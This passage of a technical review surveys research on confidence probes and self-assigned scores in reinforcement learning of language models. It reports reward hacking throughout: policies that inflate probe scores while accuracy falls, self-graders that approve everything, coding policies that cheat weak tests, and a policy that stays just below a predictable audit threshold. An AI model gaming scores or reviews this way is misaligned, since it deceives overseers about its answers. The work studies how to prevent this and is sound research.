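The probe worked very well as a filter. The half of the answers with the highest scores were 98% correct, and the top third were 99.2% correct. Out of 100 answers, about 55 would be right. Accepting the top-scoring 50 would let in one wrong answer and reject about six right ones. Even a perfect ranking could accept only 55 without error. The larger model was at least 93% accurate on about half of its answers.

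The probe could also choose among attempts. Taking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Sampling until an attempt scored at least 0.95, with a limit of 16, reached 67.5% and used 6.3 attempts on average.

### Looking for answers the model knows but does not give

Outcome rewards might cause a model's hidden states to represent one answer as correct while the model commits to another. Yeung and Ramaswamy call this pattern "knows-but-doesn't-say". They could look for it because the policy wrote several answers in a row in 84% of the test attempts. In 490 attempts, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. They reasoned that if the network still encoded the correct answer, the probe's score might stay high at the wrong one.

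For this test they fitted a separate probe to the hidden state at the token that opens each answer. It had an AUROC of 0.920.

| First and last answer | Attempts | Average score at first | Average score at last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 2,983 | 0.874 | 0.823 |
| Right, then wrong | 490 | 0.856 | 0.154 |
| Wrong, then right | 150 | 0.156 | 0.580 |
| Both wrong | 1,835 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

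When the policy replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the score fell to 0.154, not far above the 0.088 for attempts that were wrong throughout. The score followed the answer the policy was about to give, and the researchers found no sign of a hidden correct answer.

This negative result supports only a narrow conclusion, because the probe learned to predict whether the next answer is right. It should therefore output a low score before a wrong answer, whatever else the hidden state contains. A more direct test would fit a new probe at the last answer to predict whether the first one had been right. The repeated answers were also a side effect of the evaluation software. During RL, sampling stopped after one answer, so training never rewarded the policy for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The larger model almost never repeated itself, and Yeung and Ramaswamy leave the question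 open at that size.

### The score as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the checker's reward with the probe's score. They kept the probe's weights fixed, but its input came from a copy of the policy that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round. One run started from the policy already trained with RL, and the other from the model before RL. They logged the checker's results but did not use them in training.

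| Training step | Score, started after RL | Checker, started after RL | Score, started before RL | Checker, started before RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

They report that accuracy fell by 25 points in the first run and 22 in the second, but the first figure comes from the training log and the second from a separate evaluation. In that evaluation, accuracy fell 31 points in the first run, from 55.0% to 23.6%, and 22 points in the second, from 29.0% to 7.3%.

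In both runs, the policy came to produce answers with features that had correlated with correctness in the probe's training data but do not make an answer correct. A simple count of such features correlated with correctness at 0.32 under ordinary RL and at 0.03 after the run that started before RL.

The score is inflated, as in the hundred-answer example, but far more severely. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy, so it must have been at least 0.67 at the end of one run and 0.82 at the end of the other. For about 30 steps of the first run, nothing looked wrong. A developer without a checker would have seen only a rising score.

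Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the policy's "gradient access" to the probe. But a policy can learn to raise a rewarded score without any gradient passing through the probe, so a stop-gradient would not have helped.

They don't report results from a new probe trained on the damaged policies either, so it is unclear whether the trunk still held good information about correctness that the old probe decoded incorrectly.

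They tested whether the policy had begun to use the probe's direction by adding it to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning and letting the model continue. In the original policy, the effect on accuracy was no different from that of a random direction. After the first reward run, accuracy at one strength was 8.3 points higher than with a random direction, and they conclude that training had given the direction a partial causal role. The evidence is thin because, with 97 starting points per condition, this difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points if the two sets of answers are independent, and the effect was negative at twice the strength.

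### Keeping the checker as the target

The score can enter training without becoming the goal. One option is to use it as the baseline. With several answers to one problem, the advantage of answer i would be

advantage of i = checker's reward for i − average probe score of the other answers.

If the other answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the baseline is 0.4. A right answer then has an advantage of 0.6, and a readable wrong one has an advantage of −0.3. Raising an answer's own score does not change its advantage, because that score is not included in its baseline.

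The baseline also leaves the average update unchanged. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the answer. If π(y) is the probability of answer y and the baseline b does not depend on which y the policy samples, the baseline contributes on average

b × Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = b × ∇ Σ π(y) = b × ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Using each answer's own score would break this rule. Training would then reward correctness minus score, and the policy could gain by giving right answers that the probe rates as wrong.

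Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this baseline but did not run the comparison, so it remains a theoretical proposal in their report. Choi and colleagues trained on maths with a linear probe as the baseline and got slightly better results than PPO with a separate critic.

They did test the second option, which is to multiply the score by the checker's result. A readable wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, even with a perfect score, while a right answer scored at 0.9 earns 0.9. After 100 steps, first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary RL on the same 500 problems. The difference is not significant when each problem counts once, but there was no collapse.

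Multiplying the checker's reward by the probe's score protects accuracy better than it protects the reliability of the score. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right. With the checker alone, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With the product, the attempts that the probe scores higher still get positive advantages, so training pushes the policy to raise the score on right answers. If whatever raises the score also appears in wrong answers, the probe will become overconfident. Yeung and Ramaswamy measured accuracy after this training but not the probe's calibration or AUROC.

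In another experiment, they sampled eight attempts per problem and updated the policy on only the four that the probe scored highest. The reward still came from the checker. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly different from ordinary RL, but the policy wrote about half as many answers per attempt. So a probe can change the policy's behavior even when it only selects examples.

All of these are single runs on one puzzle with one RL algorithm. They show that a very accurate probe can fail badly as a reward, but not how often or how quickly this would happen in a larger model.

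### A probe on models that learned to reason by imitation

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already found that probes can give well-calibrated estimates of correctness in models that reason at length. Such models often write an answer, express doubt about it and try again. The researchers split each reasoning text into parts that end in an intermediate answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer was right. They then trained a small network to predict that judgement from the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part. In many cases a linear probe did about as well as a larger one.

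Across six models and four datasets, ECE was mostly at or below 0.10, with a maximum of 0.14. The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar problems. A probe fitted to one model's answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an ECE of 0.03 on MATH but 0.28 on the harder AIME competition. Its AUROC on AIME was still 0.76.

The probe could also stop the model once it had reached a correct answer. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy was unchanged. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

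Five of the six models had no RL in their reasoning training, so these results add little evidence that RL improves a model's ability to judge its own correctness. Their developers fine-tuned these five, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in the token-saving experiment, on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Only QwQ-32B learned to reason through RL, and its ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.13, much like the others'.

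Zhang and colleagues also fitted a probe to an ordinary Llama model of the same size, which gives short solutions, and that probe did much worse. Learning to imitate long reasoning may therefore be enough to produce a strong signal. But the two models write very different solutions, and a long one that includes checks gives any probe more information.

### When the hidden states move

The Countdown probe lost little performance when it was moved between checkpoints, but 100 training steps is a short run. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how hidden states changed in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, with the same dictionary for all checkpoints. The model's use of only about ten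 directions changed substantially. The largest change was 0.060 at layer 27 and 0.013 at layer 6, so a head on an earlier layer may stay accurate for longer. However, they took these measurements at the end of the question, and a head that scores answers reads hidden states later in the text.

That difference can matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training on judgements about who wrote a text. Probes on the text's tokens transferred between them with little loss. From the middle layers onward, the models differed in the hidden states after the text, where the model forms its answer.

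A fixed probe lost more accuracy over a longer RL run. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a seven-billion-parameter model through RL on coding. Their probe predicted which task the prompt had assigned to a given name, not whether an answer was right. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when they kept it fixed, and to 0.792 when they refitted it at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest could be lost information or information that a linear probe can no longer use, and they warn that their comparison can't separate the two.

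Refitting probes has worked better after supervised fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed probes for properties such as harmful requests and personal data on two models. Fine-tuning with small adapters lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision caused a drop that large in only about 2% of cases. In a smaller check, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

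A developer can also repair an old probe without new labels. The method is to run the same texts through the old and new networks and fit a matrix A and an offset b so that

old hidden state ≈ A × new hidden state + b.

The old probe can then score the translated states. If it originally computed w · h + c before mapping the result to a probability, it now computes w · (A × h + b) + c, which is still a linear function of the new hidden state h. So this repair can't extract anything that a well-fitted new linear probe would miss, but it doesn't need labels for the texts.

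In one set of experiments, Duan repaired all 111 stale cases this way, although a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same on much smaller models under more severe conditions. After 1,500 further training steps, the old probes performed close to chance, and a map of this kind restored them in all nine cases. Rotating the hidden states recovered only about half of the loss, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions.

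Such a map solves only part of the problem for a confidence head. A harmful request is still harmful after the model changes, so its old label remains valid. But the probability that a policy will answer a question correctly changes as the policy improves, so a realigned P(IK) head would output the old policy's success rates. Correcting them requires graded answers from the new policy.

### Representation sufficiency

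No refitting can recover what the hidden states no longer contain. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, state this condition exactly. Let s be the question and everything the model has written so far, and let V(s) be the probability that it will go on to a correct answer. Let h be the hidden states that the head takes as input. With a strictly proper loss, enough data and no limit on its form, the best head outputs

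average of V(s) over all texts s that lead to the same h.

The head must give the same score to every text with the same h, and a strictly proper loss is lowest when that score equals the share of those cases that end in a correct answer. The output equals V(s) for every text only if h keeps everything in s that is relevant to success. Subhnil and colleagues call this condition representation sufficiency.

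Suppose two equally common texts have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, but the network maps both to the same hidden state. The best possible head gives both a score of 0.6. That score is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of these cases succeed, so ECE does not reveal the problem. The Brier score is worse, at 0.24 instead of the 0.15 that the two true probabilities would give.

The condition applies to the head's input, not to the whole network. A head on the last layer may lack information that is still available in a middle layer or at an earlier token. Because the network computes h from the text, no head can beat an ideal predictor that has the full text and knows how the model behaves.

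A well-calibrated head can still score different kinds of mistake very differently. Subhnil and colleagues fitted a correctness head to Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Its ECE was 0.014 and 0.024, and its AUROC was 0.81 for both, only slightly above the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used eleven simple text features. For the larger model, the head gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the wrong answers where another attempt could still have succeeded, and to 81% of those where one step had put the solution out of reach.

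Missing information in the trunk may not be the cause of this pattern. Another head on the same hidden states, trained with different labels and settings, ranked those two groups of mistakes in the opposite order. The researchers did not test whether their hidden states contained enough information. A developer who sees such a pattern should try other training labels before concluding that the trunk lacks information.

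Dingeto reports a case in which fresh probes got worse too. Dingeto added heads to Pythia-160M, a small language model, and let their gradients train the trunk to track whether certain words had appeared in the text. New probes then detected those words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of further training without the heads, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps they reached about 0.80, close to the result for a model that had never had the heads. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.85 to 0.90. The heads tracked the presence of words rather than correctness, but the result suggests that a head's gradient may have to stay on, at least some of the time, if the task alone does not train the trunk to keep the information the head needs.

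## When the model's own score enters the reward: experiments by Goodfire and Cohere

The Countdown policy learned to get high scores from a correctness probe while its answers got worse. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, also rewarded a model with probe scores, but the model's answers improved. Cohere, a developer of language models, used one set of weights both to write the answers and to grade them, instead of using a probe. Without extra safeguards, that model got much worse at its task.

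### Goodfire's probes for unsupported claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the false claims that Google's Gemma 3 12B makes in long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro can check such claims with a web search, but each answer contains about 65 of them, so using Gemini to compute the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. The team instead had Gemini label a large set of answers once and trained probes to reproduce its labels. Computing the reward with probes cost about $3,800 for the same 300 steps, not counting the original labels.

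The method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), uses four probes. They are small attention networks, so they can combine hidden states from many tokens.

- The first finds the checkable claims in an answer, such as names, dates and citations.
- The second estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported, which the paper calls a hallucination.
- The third estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
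- The fourth estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

At each training step, the policy writes answers, and the first two probes flag claims with an estimated hallucination probability of at least 0.7. The policy then receives each flagged claim in a separate prompt and keeps, corrects or retracts it. The third or fourth probe scores the policy's response, and that score is the main part of the reward. The original Gemma also checks the text, and vague or unreadable text gets no reward or a small penalty. The reward for a retraction is at most about two thirds of the reward for a correction, because otherwise the policy could retract everything.

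During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the text that the policy wrote, and the probes score the copy's hidden states rather than the policy's. Goodfire's article *Features as Rewards* explains that no gradient flows through the probes, so the policy learns to write text that scores well.

A frozen copy gives more protection than a stop-gradient on a live trunk, because policy updates can shift a live trunk's hidden states for a given text and so change its score. A frozen copy always gives the same text in the same context the same score, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing something different. The Countdown researchers, by contrast, reloaded their copy from the latest policy every round.

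But the new text does not have to be better. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used fixed reward models, separate from the policy, to score its answers. Two of these, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, did not check facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The Llama model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it left most plain factual questions unanswered.

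### What the 58% includes

Goodfire's full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as counted by Gemini. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained policy making fewer unsupported claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into answers while the model was still writing them, which made the rest of the text more accurate. The corrections and retractions themselves contributed the remaining 13.

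The full system therefore needs the probes at answering time, and for each flagged claim it picks the best of 32 attempts. Without reinforcement learning, the original model got a reduction of about 31% from the same monitoring and inserted corrections. A developer who deployed the trained policy without the probes would get only the 10% reduction.

The policy achieved this while making almost as many checkable claims per answer, 63.4 without inserted corrections compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, except on MMLU, where its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

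The first two probes still worked as monitors on the trained policy's own hidden states. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. But the policy never earned reward for changing these two probes' scores, so this mainly tests whether they stayed accurate as training changed the hidden states.

The other two probes are a better test of inflation, because the policy had trained for 360 steps to score well on them. Prasad and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per flagged claim, used the probes to help pick one, and had Gemini judge the choice. The success rate was almost the same whether the probes ran on the original model or the trained policy. The probes could therefore still rank attempts usefully, but the comparison used a single training run and did not test calibration. The share of attempts that Gemini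 judged successful also rose during training.

They conclude that in this case the policy found it easier to learn the desired behaviour than to evade the probes, and warn that more training could change that. They credit the frozen copy and the checks on the text for this. Without a matching run with the probes on the live policy, it is unclear how much the frozen copy contributed. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final judgements, so any mistakes it makes consistently might not show up in the results, although the team checked samples by hand.

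*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) finds that a model learns to evade a detector that stays fixed during training, whereas a detector refitted along the way keeps improving the model's behaviour.

### Cohere's model grades itself

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer has exactly three bullet points. A grader answered the questions, and the reward depended on the share of items that passed. The team measured real performance on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly.

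With separate, fixed graders, the method raised IFEval accuracy from 73.9% to 84.2% when the grader had 20 billion parameters and to 85.0% when it had 120 billion. The team then used the same weights for answering and grading, which avoids running a second model.

Sharing weights adds a second way to increase the reward. If π(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its grade, the average reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all answers. A small change in the weights changes this by

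Σ R(y) × (change in π(y)) + Σ π(y) × (change in R(y)).

The first term grows when the policy shifts towards answers that already get high grades. The second grows when the grader gives higher grades to the answers the policy already produces. The second term is zero when the grader is separate and fixed.

Suppose 40% of the answers are right, and the grader approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Raising accuracy to 60% would raise the reward to 0.62. With accuracy still at 40%, approving half of the wrong answers would raise it to 0.66, and approving every answer would raise it to 1.

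Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse. When they trained the shared model without safeguards, its IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. When they used the initial model as a fixed grader instead, accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. The weak grader did not improve accuracy, but the large drop seems to have come from letting the grader change along with the policy. The comparison is inexact because the runs differ in length.

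A stop-gradient on the grade would remove the second term, but the grader would still change, because every update to the answers also changes the weights that produce the grades. The grader could become more lenient as a side effect, though the reward would no longer directly train it to.

### Keeping the grader strict

As a safeguard, the team trains the grader as well as the policy. Some of the grader's training data are examples with known correct verdicts on checklist items. Others are replayed answers from the current policy, which the grader labels itself by voting several times on each item. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are yes and a negative one if at most 37.5% are, and the team leaves out the rest. Replay keeps the grader's training data close to the policy's current answers, but it can't correct an error that the grader makes consistently, because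 the labels would contain the same error.

The last safeguard is a penalty on yes votes. It applies only to answers that failed at least one checklist item, and only to items that got at least one yes vote.

The penalty is based on what the best policy would be for a given grader. If training also keeps the policy close to a reference model, the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

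π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near it. Adding the same amount to every grade leaves these probabilities unchanged, since they still have to add up to 1. A grader trained to make this policy favour known good answers therefore gains nothing from uniform leniency. Its gradient raises the grades of good answers and lowers the grades of whatever the policy tends to write. The penalty approximates the second part, and restricting it to failed answers avoids punishing real successes.

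| Training of the shared model | IFEval accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, strong penalty, 3 votes | 74.77% |
| Weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Replay added | 76.27% |
| 8 votes instead of 3 | 77.02% |

The best version gained 3.1 points. If each score comes from one pass over the 541 prompts, its standard error is nearly 2 points, so the small differences between rows are weak evidence about which safeguard matters most. These runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they had less time to deteriorate than the unprotected run, which lasted 400. The results show that self-grading can help for a while, but not that the safeguards would prevent a later collapse. A separate 20-billion-parameter grader raised accuracy to 82.4% in 200 steps, so self-grading seems to have limited performance considerably.

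### LaSeR fits the score to an outside verifier

A self-assigned score has less room to drift if an outside verifier checks every training answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, trained models on maths this way. Their score comes from the ordinary token head. After the model finishes an answer, they look up the probability it gives to a special token that it otherwise never uses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score is

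score = 0.1 × (log-probability of the token + 23).

The original model gives this token a log-probability of about −23, so scores start near 0. A score of 1 requires a log-probability of −13, which is a probability of about two in a million. The token therefore almost never appears in the text, and training the score barely changes the probabilities of other tokens.

The training loss adds a squared error to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

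total loss = policy loss + 0.1 × w × (score − verifier's reward)².

The verifier's reward is 1 or 0 as usual, and w gives right and wrong answers equal total weight in each batch. There is no stop-gradient, so the second term also trains the trunk.

The weight w distorts the scores just as the class weights do in Alves and Vermeersch's head. The scores can therefore be used for a verdict with a cutoff at 0.5, but they are not probabilities.

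Yang and colleagues scored the accuracy of these verdicts with F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones. For comparison, they asked models trained with ordinary GRPO to judge their own answers in a separate prompt. The table gives averages over maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Maths accuracy, GRPO | Maths accuracy, LaSeR | Self-check F1, GRPO | Self-check F1, LaSeR |
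| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 77.6% |

The self-checks improved a lot, and accuracy did not fall. On the Qwen model's answers, a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model got an F1 of 80.0%, about the same as the model's own score did. But the GRPO models had no training in checking answers, so the table doesn't show how LaSeR compares with a probe fitted afterwards.

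After a warm-up period, LaSeR also uses the score in the policy's reward, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the verifier. In a group of eight answers, half of them right, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 from the verifier and at most √7, or about 2.6, from the score. The weighted total is at most −0.9 + 0.26 = −0.64, so in this group a high score can reduce the penalty for a wrong answer but can't turn it into a reward.

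If every answer in a group is wrong, however, the verifier gives them all an advantage of zero, so only the score distinguishes them. Training can then make wrong answers with high scores more likely. LaSeR limits this by ignoring the score in groups where it hardly varies. The squared error also pulls the scores of wrong answers back towards 0.

Using the score in the reward raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points and changed F1 by less than 1 point. Outside maths, where the verifier was a small language model, F1 was only 65% to 70%. Including the score in the reward lowered performance there, so the researchers left it out.

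A developer can also reward the score for being accurate instead of high. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) takes the score from an estimator on the hidden states and subtracts (score − correctness)² from the reward for correctness, so a score of 0.9 on a wrong answer reduces the reward by 0.81. The MIT group used the same reward for stated confidence. It too requires knowing whether each training answer is right.

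### When the score decides which answers people review

A confidence score can affect the reward even if no reward formula mentions it. Suppose a firm sends only low-scoring answers to reviewers and later trains the policy on the outcomes. The firm treats every unreviewed answer as correct and gives it a reward of 1. A reviewed answer gets 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The argument that follows is based on these rewards, not on experimental results.

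Let s be the chance that an answer skips review. A right answer earns 1 either way. A wrong one earns

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s,

which is exactly its chance of skipping review. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p + (1 − p)s.

A small increase in p raises this by 1 − s times that increase, and a small increase in s raises it by 1 − p times that increase. Once answers skip review more often than they are right, increasing the chance of skipping review raises it more than an equal increase in accuracy does. If every answer skips review, greater accuracy doesn't raise it at all.

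In the earlier example of 100 answers, the gate accepted 50 answers scored at 0.9 and sent 50 scored at 0.6 to a reviewer. The firm would pay for 80 answers: all of the first 50, including 5 errors, and the 30 right answers in the second 50. If the policy learned to push the second group's scores above 0.7 without changing its answers, the firm would pay for all 100, although only 75 would be right. Only the 20 errors in the second group would earn more, because right answers already earn 1. The incentive to raise scores therefore applies only to wrong answers, so it harms the head's ranking as well as its calibration.

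A stop-gradient does not remove this incentive, because reinforcement learning treats the reward as a plain number and does not need its gradient. Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer in two equally common ways. The hesitant version has a 0.2 chance of skipping review, and the confident version has a 0.9 chance. Their average reward is 0.55, so the hesitant version has an expected advantage of −0.35 and the confident one +0.35. Training therefore makes the confident version more common, even if the head is frozen or reads a separate copy of the network, as Goodfire's probes do, because the sampled text still determines the score.

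### Paying only for random audits

The developer can remove the incentive by rewarding only answers that a person checks, with those answers chosen at random regardless of their score. If a person checks each answer with probability a, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Payment rule | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreviewed answers count as correct | 1 | s |
| The same, plus random audits of answers that skip review | 1 | s(1 − a) |
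| Only randomly audited answers earn anything | a | 0 |

Under the last rule, the score has no effect on the reward. Adding random audits to the first rule is not enough, because with a 10% chance of an audit, a wrong answer that always skips the normal review still gets an average reward of 0.9.

Reviewers can still read the low-scoring answers before the firm acts on them, but the developer has to be careful when using those reviews to set rewards. If every reviewed right answer received a reward of 1 and every unreviewed answer received 0, right answers would receive more reward if they scored low, because low scores lead to review. Dividing each reward by the answer's chance of review fixes this, as long as that chance is never zero.

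Random audits make training noisier. If a fraction a of answers is audited, the developer has to reward each audited right answer with 1/a to keep the average reward for a right answer at 1. The reward for a right answer then has a variance of 1/a − 1, which is 9 at a 10% audit rate. The argument also depends on auditors being able to recognise a wrong answer and on the policy being unable to predict which answers they will check.

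### Experiments with audits

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested similar rewards on programming problems. Their model could pass a weak test by cheating, for instance by writing its own test function. Answers that passed the weak test received a reward of 3.5. A stronger test checked a third of them, and the cheats it caught received −2.5. When individual answers were chosen at random for checking, cheating still made up 46% to 56% of answers late in training.

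The average rewards help to explain this. Cheating received an average of 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) ≈ 1.5, while an honest attempt that failed received 0.5. The reward for a caught cheat would have to be about −5.6 to bring the average for cheating down to 0.5.

On another task, Li and colleagues tried two corrections of this kind. Both reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with a method that first checked groups with few passing answers. Checking every answer brought accuracy within about two points of that method. They therefore attribute much of the loss to noise and to how the audits were spread across groups. A developer who uses only random audits may remove the incentive to cheat and still get a less accurate policy.

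*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) had more success with partial audits. A small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training update raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing all of them.

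Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the review incentive directly. An imperfect reward model scored each answer, and an audit replaced that score with a more reliable one, minus a penalty if the original was much too high. In one version, an answer was audited if two reward models disagreed about it by more than a fixed threshold. The policy then produced slightly more answers just below the threshold than expected, a first sign that a policy can learn to stay below a threshold it can predict. But both reward models were separate from the policy, so the experiment does not show how quickly a policy would learn to avoid reviews triggered by its own confidence.
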